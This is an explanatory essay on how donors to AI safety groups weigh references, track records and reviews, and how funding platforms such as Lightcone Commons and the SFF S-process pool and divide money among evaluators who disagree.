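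Favouritism makes a friend's praise less useful to a donor but makes a friend's criticism more useful. Suppose a donor thinks a group is equally likely to be good or bad. Out of loyalty, a friend would recommend a bad group 60% of the time, and would recommend a good one 90% of the time. A less well-informed stranger would recommend a bad group 35% of the time and a good one 70% of the time. If the friend recommends the group, the chance that it is good rises to 60%, compared with 67% if the stranger does. If the friend doesn't recommend it, the chance falls to 20%, compared with 32% for the stranger.

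| What the donor hears | Chance that the group is good |
|---|---|
| The friend recommends it | 60% |
| The stranger recommends it | 67% |
| The friend advises against it | 20% |
| The stranger advises against it | 32% |

A donor should therefore take a friend's warning very seriously but get a second opinion on a friend's enthusiasm. It also helps to ask factual questions, because loyalty is less likely to affect the answer to "Did she finish the last project on time?" than the answer to "Is she good?" Disclosing a friendship lets outsiders give the praise less weight, but they still have to guess how much less.

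References from famous people have a different weakness, because a famous supporter may not agree with the organisation's central claims. Supporters of the Singularity Institute had pointed to the backing of the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Karnofsky had watched both men speak and thought they disagreed with the institute's central claims. They might have backed it because of its conference or a general interest in technology. A donor should find out exactly what a famous supporter agrees with.

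Personal connections also affect who gets considered at all. A capable researcher who lives far from San Francisco and knows nobody at a foundation may never get as far as a reference check. Open applications reduce this problem, but only if evaluators will spend time on strangers whose work takes longer to understand.

### Records, rewards and public reviews

A track record is good evidence that people can repeat what they have done, but weaker evidence that they can do something new. MIRI was writing in depth about how to align an AI's values by 2001, when hardly anyone else was. It noticed the problem remarkably early, but most of Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted that MIRI was making much progress towards solving it. A donor funding a research group's first lobbying campaign should be similarly careful, however good the group's papers are.

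An organisation can build a track record faster by writing down forecasts. MIRI wrote down what it expected the reviewers to say, published the predictions and found that they were mostly right. Donors could ask any applicant to predict how many people it will hire, which experiments will work or which officials will agree to meet it. Within a year they would know something about the applicant's judgement and honesty, even if they had learned nothing about extinction risk. But applicants may predict only what they are sure to achieve.

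Some donors prefer to pay for work after it has succeeded, which is called retrospective funding. Part of the first MIRI grant was retrospective, because the advisers and staff generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early writing. Finished work is easier to judge than a plan, and the prospect of a reward may encourage others. But retrospective funding does little for people who can't afford to work unpaid until a donor notices them.

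Retrospective funding can also reward recklessness. Suppose a publicity stunt has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 20 units of harm. On average it does 5 units of harm. But if donors pay for successes and ignore failures, the organisers have a 50% chance of a reward and face no penalty if the stunt does harm. A retrospective funder should therefore ask what a sensible person would have expected at the time, and refuse to pay for a bad gamble that happened to succeed.

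Public reviews let small donors share the work of assessment. From 2016 to 2021, a donor writing under the name Larks published a long comparison of AI safety charities every December. Larks read the research each group had produced that year and compared it with the group's budget. Larks also compared each group's savings with its spending, to see how urgently it needed money. Larks wrote where he had chosen to donate in a simple code, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.

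Reviews like these can show that a well-funded group has published very little, or that a small one has done a surprising amount. They work badly for groups whose output is private. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new research secret by default, which left outsiders with little to assess. Most policy advice leaves them with equally little. Dividing a year's papers by a year's budget also gives the average output per dollar, not what extra funding would produce. If the founders wrote all the best papers, a larger budget may mostly pay for weaker ones. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for work by its newer staff, which is a simple way to check this, and a small donor can ask for the same.

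## How far evaluators agree when they read the same applications

Donors who share what they know about an organisation should disagree less than donors who don't. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in outlook, such as beliefs about how hard it is to make AI safe, which are a reason to choose an evaluator carefully. Some is chance, such as when an evaluator is tired or doesn't finish reading the application, and donors can reduce its effect by asking several evaluators and averaging their judgements.

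### An unusual list

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in the summer of 2026, lets many funders and evaluators share one pool of applications. Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them, and funders decide whose ranking to follow. In his launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Besides Tallinn and Moskovitz, the funders included the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, which planned to contribute about $2 million each.

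The round ended that autumn. In November, the *Lightcone Commons* evaluator who doubts bipartisan lobbyists published a detailed list of recommendations. They led to about $5 million in grants, roughly a quarter of what Habryka had expected the whole round to distribute. The evaluator also wrote that the platform's headline totals were wrong because they left out grants hidden from the public.

The evaluator sent 53% of the money to policy, 26% to "epistemics" (work that helps people find out what is true), 17% to advocacy and only 4% to safety research. The evaluator gave two reasons for the last figure: some safety research seems to subsidise AI companies, and "I don't know what good AI safety work looks like". The first reason is a difference of outlook but the second is a lack of expertise, so a donor who follows this list should not treat the 4% as a judgement of how valuable safety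 research is.

The table shows some of the public entries. Each sum is the amount the evaluator wanted the project to receive, and other people often paid part of it.

| Project | Sum | Evaluator's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow Infrastructure, a planned venue | $1.24 million | Cheap, and people in politics liked the idea of a place to meet AI safety people |
| 80,000 Hours' video team | $1.16 million | Honest about AI risk, and accurate on a subject the evaluator knew well |
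| AI Impacts | $700,000 | Began surveying AI researchers early |
| Rationality meetups | $700,000 | Respect for the organiser's judgement |
| Technology Strategy Roleplay | $300,000 | Acting out decisions may help politicians avoid bad ones |
| Swift Centre | $150,000 | Provides forecasts for people who can't pay for them |
| A randomised trial at MIT | $100,000 | Seemed sensible, but the evaluator had forgotten the details |

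About $2 million of the money the evaluator recommended went to close friends or involved another clear conflict of interest. For example, the evaluator works part-time for the Swift Centre and used to be in a relationship with the founder of AI Impacts. The evaluator told the funders about these conflicts and did not recommend their own company. Most of the policy groups asked to stay private, so outsiders can't check the reasons for the largest share of the money.

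The evaluators' lists overlapped more than one evaluator's comparison suggests. Judging by eye, that evaluator thought only one other list was less like the main picks, and theirs left out many of the other evaluators' favourites. Funding reached $11.2 million down their ranking, but only about $5 million of that counted as theirs. The other $6 million was either money directed by people who wanted the same projects or grants that funders vetoed. The evaluator doesn't separate the two, so other people may have funded as much as 55% of that $11.2 million.

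The evaluator had not expected to direct so much money, and was told that the list's differences from other evaluators' lists had probably attracted it. Evaluators earn 2% of what they direct, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, so this one received about $100,000. It makes sense to pay an evaluator who notices what others miss, but a list drawn up at random would also look different. The evaluator said they would have spent more time on the work if they had known how much money they would direct.

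### Three tracks and one pool of applications

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has published more data. In 2024 and 2025, twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, with six people in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. All three tracks could fund any application that had passed an initial screening. The fund also calculated what an average of all twelve recommenders would support, and allocated some of the money on that basis. The table combines the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Its last three rows come from counting the published grants.

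| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total recommended | $19.0 million | $34.3 million |
| Main Track | $11.8 million | $15.0 million |
| Freedom Track | $3.3 million | $14.0 million |
| Fairness Track | $2.3 million | $1.8 million |
| Average recommender | $1.7 million | $3.6 million |
| Grants with money from one track | 54 of 80 | 33 of 88 |
| Grants with money from two tracks | 20 of 80 | 46 of 88 |
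| Grants with money from all three | 3 of 80 | 9 of 88 |

In 2024 the remaining three grants came from the average recommender alone.

The Fairness Track's overlap with the other tracks changed the most. In 2024, 93% of its money went to groups that neither of the other tracks funded, including university researchers at Berkeley, Brown and Cambridge. In 2025, that share was 28%. The track's membership had partly changed, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that recommenders in all the tracks had often funded applications aimed at another track. There was also much more money overall, so evaluators could fund applications further down their lists and were more likely to choose the same ones. These changes make it risky to treat either year's overlap as the normal level of agreement among experts.

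Grants are also an imperfect measure of evaluators' opinions. If one track has already given a group all the money it can use, another track may like the group just as much and give it nothing. Conflicts of interest can also affect grants. In 2025 MIRI received $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track, but two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI. Under the rules of an earlier round, recommenders could not direct money to a group if they had a conflict of interest. The other four recommenders may still have been unenthusiastic about MIRI, but the gap exaggerates how far the tracks disagreed.

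Mowshowitz was on the Freedom Track, which gave his first choice, Lightcone Infrastructure, only $26,000. The Main Track gave it $1,245,000. The amounts alone could be misread as a sign that the Freedom Track's members disliked Lightcone.

The average recommender's allocations roughly show which groups had broad support. They accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 that FAR.AI received in 2025, and more than half of the money for GovAI and for the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. MIRI and the research group PIBBSS got nothing from the average recommender, although the Freedom Track gave PIBBSS about $1 million. Some groups get funded because almost every recommender ranks them fairly high, and others because a few recommenders like them very much.

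The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds, including $10 million to $20 million through a main track with six recommenders, according to its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2026). Tallinn and Moskovitz put $63 million into the main round, well above the plan.

### Nine minutes for each application

The time recommenders spent did not increase in line with the money. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes judging more than 200 applications that remained after the initial screening in the 2026 round. The fund asks recommenders for about 30 hours of work, or nine minutes per application if divided equally. Mowshowitz has always spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and he already knew many of the applicants. He still felt short of time and thought the process "was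 clearly breaking down".

Some of the 30 hours is also spent on procedure. Mowshowitz complains that recommenders had to return to every application several times, often with little benefit, and do much of the work in small pieces. He found the 2026 round's AI tools really helpful and thought better software could save much more time. He also found it hard to reduce many conflicting considerations to a single value for the next dollar.

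The fund asks recommenders to skim every application but not to evaluate each one in depth, as one of its staff explained in a reply to Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* post. Habryka dropped the skimming requirement for his own platform, where evaluators can concentrate on subjects they know. Mowshowitz planned to leave out anything beyond his main interests, so a project's absence from his list is little evidence of its quality. Evaluators can also recommend groups that never applied, so they may not all be choosing from the same set.

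Limited time can make evaluators with identical tastes look as if they disagree. Suppose two evaluators would both fund the same 20 of 200 applications if they had time to read them all carefully, but each can read only a random half. Each will choose about ten of the 20, and they will have only about five choices in common. A donor comparing their choices might wrongly conclude that they had different theories of AI risk.

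Habryka suggests that funders set aside about 50 hours to pick organisations themselves, or about ten to choose an evaluator they don't already know.

### What happens in controlled studies

Researchers have measured disagreement more carefully in other fields by giving several reviewers the same work. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer, Filut and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health, the country's main public funder of medical research. In the experiment, 43 experienced reviewers assessed 25 real proposals and showed no agreement about quality, in either their scores or their written comments. Two scores for the same proposal were, on average, as far apart as two scores for different proposals.

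Reviewers also converted their opinions into numbers differently. Two people could list the same number of strengths and weaknesses and give very different scores. Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund have a harder conversion to make because they must state how much each additional dollar to a group is worth.

All 25 proposals had eventually won funding, so none was really poor, and the result does not show that reviewers can't tell good proposals from bad ones. *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) used real data from a full range of proposals and found that measured agreement can fall to zero when researchers look only at the best ones. Reviewers may agree about which proposals are hopeless and still be unable to rank the rest.

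The Survival and Flourishing Fund also screens out weak applications, so its recommenders should find it hard to agree on the rest. These disagreements matter little if the remaining applications are about equally good, but they matter much more if one project is worth far more than all the others, as many of the researchers in Sempere's experiment believed was true of the 2018 grants.

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 papers from across the full range of submissions to two separate committees, each of which decided which to accept.

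| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%. Because they rejected most papers, much of their agreement was about rejections. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They had 22 accepted papers in common, compared with about 11 if they had chosen the same number at random. Their judgement was clearly better than chance, but whether a borderline paper was accepted depended partly on luck.

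In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, attributed half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. Among accepted papers, higher scores did not predict more citations over the following seven years, but among rejected papers they did. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying excellent ones. That is discouraging for a funder looking for rare successes, although citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's value.

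NeurIPS repeated the test in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reported that the committees disagreed on 23% of them. As in 2014, about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if different people had reviewed them. The conference had grown several times over since then, but its decisions had not become noticeably less consistent. The results also suggested that accepting fewer papers would make the choice more arbitrary.

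*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a test that is closer to the work of donors to AI safety. The task was to pick, from each of 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, the one that experts had judged better. *TASTE* estimates that a person would match the experts' choice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best AI model matched it 60% of the time. Three newer models did no better when Sarah Wang tested them in November, so evaluators who use AI to get through 200 applications should not yet rely on it to choose among them.

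The 77% figure looks much more encouraging than the NeurIPS results partly because it measures agreement differently. Suppose two evaluators' scores follow a bell curve, and they agree on which of two random proposals is better 77% of the time. If each funds the best quarter of proposals, about 64% of their choices will match. If each funds only the best twentieth, about 44% will. By the same calculation, the 2014 NeurIPS committees would have agreed on about 68% of random pairs. Two competent evaluators who mostly agree can therefore publish very different lists, especially when money is short.

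TASTE compares research proposals with each other, so it leaves out a donor's choice between funding research and funding a campaign for a pause, where differences of outlook matter most. People would probably agree less often if they had to compare a research proposal with a campaign.

### Separating chance from outlook

A funder could measure how much of the disagreement is chance by asking evaluators to score some applications twice, a few months apart. If an evaluator's two scores differ though the project hasn't changed, the difference is chance. The funder could then compare the scores of evaluators who share an outlook, such as two supporters of a pause, with the scores of evaluators who don't.

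The correlations in the table are invented. A correlation of 1 would mean the evaluators agreed perfectly on the scores, and 0 would mean they agreed no more than they would by chance.

| Two sets of scores from | Correlation | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, months apart | 0.8 | Chance, 20% of the variation |
| Two people with the same outlook | 0.6 | Personal taste, another 20% |
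| Two people with different outlooks | 0.3 | Outlook, another 30% |

The remaining 30% is what everyone agrees on. In this example, a donor who averaged the scores of four people with the same outlook would cut the part due to chance and personal taste from 40 percentage points to 10. The 30 points due to outlook would remain because all four people share it, so the donor would still have to decide which outlook to trust. The method assumes that people don't remember their first scores, and that someone sorted the people by outlook before seeing their scores.

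No funder of work on AI risk appears to have published a test like this. Sempere's experiment came closest, but each person answered twice using a different method each time, which may cause more inconsistency than asking the same question twice. It also had only six researchers, too few to compare outlooks.

The Freedom Track allows a cruder comparison, because Mowshowitz and Nell Watson both served on it in 2024 and 2025. It gave the Topos Institute, a mathematics research group, $213,000 in 2024 and $211,000 in 2025. It gave Palisade Research nothing in 2024 and $441,000 in 2025. These grants are weak evidence of how consistent the two evaluators were, because the track directed four times as much money in 2025, its anonymous third member may have changed, and the groups' work and needs had changed.

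AI safety also came close to having its own version of the NeurIPS experiment in 2023, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants held rounds at the same time with different recommenders, similar applicants and Tallinn as the largest funder of both. But they treated some of the money as overlapping when they announced the results, so the published grants are not two independent sets of decisions.

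Discussion also makes the published results harder to interpret. Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund revise their figures after talking to one another, and discussion usually brings people closer to agreement. In an earlier paper on the same medical research panels, Pier and colleagues (2017) found that after discussion, members of each panel agreed more, but the panels agreed less with one another. Agreement at the end of a meeting may therefore depend partly on who spoke first or most confidently.

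The way funders choose evaluators has the opposite effect. Habryka describes Tallinn as recruiting people he respects who have quite different perspectives, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks had different aims from the start, so these evaluators disagree more than experts in general would. With the invented correlations above, two people picked at random from a group split evenly between two outlooks would have an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.50 if 80% of the group shared one outlook. The difference is modest here, but would be larger if a funder deliberately recruited someone whose views almost nobody else held.

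The Survival and Flourishing Fund could answer much of this with little extra work. Its recommenders already enter a value for each application and adjust it as they talk, so comparing their figures from before the discussions would show how far they agreed independently. Asking each person to score ten of 200 applications a second time would add about 5% to their reading. The fund could publish the correlations without naming anyone or revealing opinions of particular applicants.

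## Whether donors should converge, and how they pool money without agreeing

Two evaluators can read the same application, compare notes and still disagree about how much good the project would do. At least one of them must be wrong, and neither can easily tell who. A theorem about probability suggests that honest, rational people should not disagree for long once they have compared notes, so lasting disagreement among donors might mean that someone is making a mistake.

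### Aumann's theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It concerns two people who start with the same probabilities, learn different things and update their beliefs correctly. If their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means both people know the figures, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

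The proof is short. If both people's probabilities are common knowledge, both people know that the true situation belongs to some set *M*, and in every situation in *M* the first person would assign the same probability, *q*₁. The average of the first person's probabilities over *M* is then *q*₁, and by the same reasoning the second person's average is *q*₂. Since they started with the same probabilities, their averages over *M* must be equal, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

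Suppose two donors start by giving a research group a 50% chance of being good. One hears praise from a referee who is right 80% of the time, and moves to 80%. The other hears criticism from a referee who is right 60% of the time, and moves to 40%. If they exchange these figures and know how reliable each referee is, each can work out what the other heard. The odds are 4 to 1 from the first referee and 2 to 3 from the second, which multiply to 8 to 3, so both donors should now put the chance at about 73%. That is above 60%, the midpoint of their earlier estimates, because the first referee is more reliable.

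Robin Hanson added, in *Disagreement Is Unpredictable* (2002), that people who meet Aumann's conditions could not predict even the direction of their next disagreement. Donors often can predict this, so they don't meet the conditions. For example, anyone who has read Michael Dickens's posts would expect him to rate a protest group more highly than Coefficient Giving does.

Donors can disagree after seeing the same evidence, partly because their starting beliefs differ. Suppose one donor gives today's safety methods a 50% chance of working on very powerful AI, and another gives them 10%. Both then see an experiment whose result is four times as likely if the methods work. The first donor should move to 80% and the second to about 31%. The gap between them grows from 40 to about 49 percentage points, although both responded correctly to the evidence.

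Donors' probabilities are not common knowledge either. Donors mostly see each other's grants, which also depend on tax, politics and how much trouble a donor is willing to take. Moskovitz stopped funding some work partly because it took too much of his attention, so his refusals are weaker evidence of his probabilities than they seem. The theorem also applies only to beliefs about facts, and two donors who agree on every probability may still differ in how much they care about the welfare of AI systems.

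Disagreement among donors therefore doesn't prove that any of them is irrational, but it is still a reason for donors to doubt their views. A donor's starting beliefs can depend on whom they happened to meet, which is poor evidence about how hard it is to make AI safe. For example, someone who first heard about AI risk from MIRI's staff may expect the problem to be much harder than someone who first heard about it inside an AI company.

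### Moving closer or standing firm

Philosophers study a narrower version of this problem, in which someone disagrees with a peer, someone just as well informed and just as good at judging the question. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic working out each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own until they have checked. Adam Elga defended a general rule of this kind, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007).

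Thomas Kelly had argued the opposite in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). He held that beliefs should follow the evidence, and that a peer's opinion doesn't change what the evidence supports. If one donor has understood a paper and another has misread it, the first needn't move halfway towards the other's view.

The problem with standing firm is that the donor who misread the paper feels just as sure as the one who read it correctly. The equal weight view also has a problem. Philosophers disagree about it, so a supporter who applies it to that dispute has to become unsure of the view itself.

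The restaurant case is persuasive because the friends use the same method and know each other's records. Elga did not think his rule would make people split the difference over abortion, since opponents usually disagree about so many related questions that neither regards the other as a peer. Supporters of a pause and funders of research are often in a similar position, because they also disagree about AI companies, politics and how hard the technical problem is.

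A donor could abuse this exception to dismiss every critic. It is fairer to judge who counts as a peer by their answers to questions outside the dispute, such as forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Donors can also split a large disagreement into smaller ones. Whether a laboratory can hire ten good engineers in a year is much like the restaurant bill, and two donors who disagree about it should probably both move toward each other's view. They have less reason to do so when they disagree about whether a pause would be wise.

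Bringing donors' estimates closer together may not change the grants much. In the earlier example, Donor 1 estimated a 50% chance of success for the research group and 10% for the advocacy group, while Donor 2 estimated 20% for both. Each donor has $2.1 million, and returns are logarithmic. If both adopt the average of their estimates, research has a 35% chance of success and advocacy 15%, so research would remove an expected 0.07% of the risk and advocacy 0.075%.

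| | Research group receives | Advocacy group receives |
|---|---|---|
| Donors keep their own estimates | $2.0 million | $2.2 million |
| Donors adopt the average | $2.03 million | $2.17 million |

When the donors have equal budgets, their opposite opinions already balance each other. If Donor 2 had $21 million, research would receive $7.4 million if the donors didn't converge and about $11.2 million if they did. A mistaken opinion matters more when a donor who controls most of the money holds it, so the largest funders have the most reason to listen to people who disagree with them.

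### What donors lose by agreeing

Suppose one theory of alignment has a 60% chance of being right, its rival has a 40% chance, and developing either takes $5 million. Ten donors with $1 million each all accept these odds. If they all back the likelier theory, it receives $10 million, twice what it needs, and there is a 40% chance that the right theory receives nothing. If five of them stubbornly prefer the rival, both theories get enough. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community can do better when its members don't all pursue the most promising approach.

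Donors who agreed on the odds could also see this and divide the theories between them, so donors don't have to disagree to fund different work. But somebody has to fund the less promising theory, and a donor who believes in it will probably look harder for people to develop it.

Copying has another drawback, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Suppose 21 donors consider a group one after another, and each donor's private assessment is right 70% of the time. Each sees what the earlier donors decided, but not why. If the first two give, the third should give too, even if their own assessment is negative, because two favourable opinions outweigh a single unfavourable one. Every later donor is in the same position, so 21 gifts may reflect only two people's opinions.

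The donors end up following a mistaken pair about 16% of the time. If all 21 had revealed their own assessments and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than 3% of the time. Copying was sensible for each donor who did it, but it kept useful information from the rest.

Donors can get most of the benefit of both approaches by keeping two estimates. The first is based only on their own reading of the evidence, and they should publish it or share it with other donors. The second also takes everyone else's opinions into account, and is the better guide to their own grants.

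### How the S-process works

The S-process lets a donor use several people's judgement without making them agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains that the S stands for simulation, because the donor and the recommenders can see what would happen to the money under many different ways of delegating it.

1. The donor chooses the recommenders. For a 2021 round Tallinn mixed newcomers with veterans and left part of the selection to chance.
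2. Each recommender enters a marginal value curve for each group they might fund. In 2021, three numbers set the curve: the value of the first dollar, the sum beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between.
3. The recommenders discuss their differences and revise their curves until the end of the last meeting. They choose topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many as they like.
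4. The donor enters similar curves for the recommenders, showing how valuable the first dollar given through each one would be and how fast that value falls. These curves determine each recommender's budget.
5. The recommenders' budgets take turns in the software, $1,000 at a time. Each $1,000 goes to the group with the highest remaining value on that recommender's curves, counting the money it has already received from the others.
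6. The donor looks at the result and can make final changes.

The important choice is in the fifth step, where the method generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*.

Suppose two recommenders have $100,000 each. Each has a favourite project that the other considers worthless. They value the first dollar to their favourite at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $200,000. Both also quite like a third project, where the first dollar is worth 6 to them and the value falls to zero at $300,000. Each recommender first puts $80,000 into their favourite, at which point another dollar there is worth 6. They then divide the rest between their favourite and the shared project. The last column shows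 what would happen if the software averaged their valuations and spent the $200,000 as one budget.

| Project | S-process | Averaged curves |
|---|---|---|
| First recommender's favourite | $89,000 | $46,000 |
| Second recommender's favourite | $89,000 | $46,000 |
| Project both quite like | $22,000 | $108,000 |

Averaging would give almost five times as much to the compromise. A donor looking for rare successes, as Karnofsky was, should prefer the S-process. But under the S-process, one badly mistaken recommender can fund a project that all the others consider useless or even harmful. The average recommender that the fund added in 2024 directs some money back to projects with broad support.

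Combining people with different tastes also increases the amount they are willing to spend. The 2021 round distributed $9.6 million, but one of its recommenders said none of them would have spent all of it alone. Together they found enough projects for nearly the whole budget.

### Splitting the bill

The S-process was built for one main donor. Habryka told Austin Chen in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he wanted a system that needed less trust and didn't depend on donors building their own foundations. The result was *Lightcone Commons*, where evaluators rank projects and indicate when to start funding the next one. For example, an evaluator might fund one project until more money there would do only as much good as money given to a second, then fund both until giving to a third would do equal good. Donors can rank evaluators, projects or a mixture.

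Several donors will often want the same project funded. As Lightcone Commons points out, charitable donors would rather give last, because whatever others pay for leaves them more to spend on what only they care about. Investors, by contrast, want to be first into a promising company, because early money buys the most shares. If the donors all wait, a project they all like may close.

Under Habryka's rule, donors share the cost in proportion to the total each is giving in the round. Suppose one donor has a budget of $2 million and wants a project to receive up to $100,000. A second has $1 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000.

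| | First donor | Second donor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000, shared two to one | $66,700 | $33,300 | $100,000 |
| Next $50,000 | None | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Whole grant | $66,700 | $83,300 | $150,000 |

The donors don't have to agree on how good the project is, or even on why it is good. The project gets as much as its most enthusiastic supporter wanted it to get, and that supporter pays $66,700 less than they would have paid alone.

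The same rule applies when two donors trust the same evaluator. Before committing, donors can simulate where their money would go. If anyone then changes their budget or priorities, everyone else can respond, and the round ends only when all of them approve their own grants. After that they have two months to send the money, and Habryka bars anyone who doesn't from future rounds.

Conditional gifts can also stop donors from waiting for others to give. Tallinn offered *Lightcone Commons* $10 million for its first round on condition that other funders also put in $10 million. They could not rely on him to fund the round alone, because if they held back, the round might have lost his money too.

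The Survival and Flourishing Fund also offers matching pledges, where a donor promises, say, two dollars for every dollar a group raises elsewhere. These are less convincing when the outside money would have arrived anyway. A reader of Habryka's announcement noticed that Moskovitz could end up matching his own money if a group counted a Coefficient grant towards a match he was funding through the new platform. Habryka dropped the special treatment of matches and tells evaluators to weigh them like any other evidence.

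### Room for gaming

Donors can still save money by hiding what they like. In the example, if the first donor kept quiet, the second would pay the whole $150,000 and the first would save $66,700. The first donor could also put only $1 million through the platform and give the other $1 million privately. The two budgets would then be equal, and the first donor's share of the project would drop to $50,000.

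Mowshowitz thinks people can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious, which would defeat the purpose. That is probably true of large, repeated tricks among a few donors who know one another. It is less convincing when a donor likes a project but keeps quiet about it, because nobody can prove what the donor thinks. The risk of gaming will grow if many new donors join who have no reputation with the others to protect.

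Applicants gain by persuading recommenders that they could use more money. Suppose a recommender values a group's first dollar at 10, with the value falling in a straight line to zero at the largest sum the group could use. If the recommender's money runs out when every project's next dollar is worth 5, the group gets half that largest sum. A group that could use $200,000 gets $100,000. If it persuades the recommender that it could use $1 million, it gets $500,000, even though its best work is the same. A careful recommender can correct for this by drawing a steeper curve, but a hurried one may enter the sum the group asked for.

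Evaluators compete for donors' trust, which could tempt them to recommend what donors want to hear. Zach Stein-Perlman, a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026, raised this worry in *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*. Habryka answered that a foundation's staff share a reputation, which gives them reason to present a united front to their donor, while independent evaluators will criticise each other's choices. The first round of Lightcone Commons gives his argument some support, since one evaluator seems to have attracted money with an unusual list. But donors benefit from criticism only if they read it, and busy donors may just choose a name they recognise.

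### Grants that other donors think harmful

Habryka deliberately left out any way for one donor to block another's grant, though donors can withhold their own money from a project and argue against it. He wants people with very different views to be able to use the same platform and share costs where they agree.

A veto would cause funders to block good projects by mistake much more often. Habryka's provisional list for the first round had eight funders. If each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking a good project harmful, the chance that at least one would block it would be 57%. Without a veto, the unilateralist's curse would remain. A compromise would be to require a second supporter only when someone gives a specific reason to expect harm. This would give the few dangerous projects more scrutiny without affecting most others.

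Donors who oppose each other could sometimes achieve more by making a deal, an idea that Toby Ord developed in *Moral Trade* (2015). Suppose one donor plans to give $100,000 to a campaign for a pause, and another plans to give the same amount to a group that lobbies against a pause. If the two gifts would roughly cancel out, both donors should prefer to put the $200,000 into something they both value, such as better security at AI companies. Bill-splitting doesn't produce deals like this, because it only helps donors who already want the same project. The donors would have to trust each other not to make the original gifts in secret.

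### Stein-Perlman's complaints

Stein-Perlman's *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) is a harsh account of serving on the fund's Main Track. He likes the basic idea of the S-process but criticises how the fund carries it out. He guesses that the fund's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, and he still considers the fund clearly good for the world. An SFF staff member replied with several corrections.

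| Complaint | Reply |
|---|---|
| Recommenders had an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in each | They had to form opinions on only 50, although total applications had risen from about 120 to 200 |
| The software regularly deleted changes | The edit log showed one note that had gone back to an earlier version and three that had lost text |
| AI gave the applications confusing names | Staff chose the names by hand |
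| Decisions come five months after the deadline | Smaller, faster grants worth over $8 million went ahead in April and May |
| The application form is far too long | A shorter one would attract more careless applications |

An hour for that many applications allows about 20 seconds each. Stein-Perlman thinks he read none in full, and says recommenders often relied on AI summaries. He also says the required tasks took much more than the promised 30 hours. Recommenders who put in more time also tend to direct more money, which gives them another reason to work longer.

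Stein-Perlman's most serious complaint is that the curves don't always match what recommenders think. One experienced recommender had entered curves under which no group could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and changed some of them after he objected. A commenter who thought they might be that recommender said the curves had made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the post. Stein-Perlman expects the problem to be worse for matching pledges, because staff explained the details only at the end and several people probably left the settings at their defaults.

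The staff member's reply corrected several details but did not answer this complaint. The complaint matters more than the software bugs because the S-process converts curves into grants mechanically. If a recommender thinks a group could use $5 million but enters a curve that stops at $1.7 million, donors will see a disagreement about the group that doesn't exist. Showing recommenders the grants their curves imply, and asking whether they would make them, should catch the larger errors. Mowshowitz, who served in the same round, considers Stein-Perlman's specific criticisms valid but takes a more positive view of the fund overall.

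One commenter, used to American medical research applications of over 100 pages, found the fund's form easy by comparison. Another could not remember any other grantmaker publicly explaining why their own foundation was doing a poor job. But the commenter with the disputed curves was holding back their greatest concern because the fund had asked them to wait until it settled a policy in September.

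Habryka's platform avoids some of these problems, because evaluators don't have to draw curves and can keep their rankings from one round to the next. But he expects 40 to 50 hours of work from a new evaluator, plus 20 to 30 hours in each quarterly round. That comes to at least 120 hours in a full first year, four times the time commitment for the older fund's single round. The work may be more useful, but people with other jobs will still struggle to find the time.

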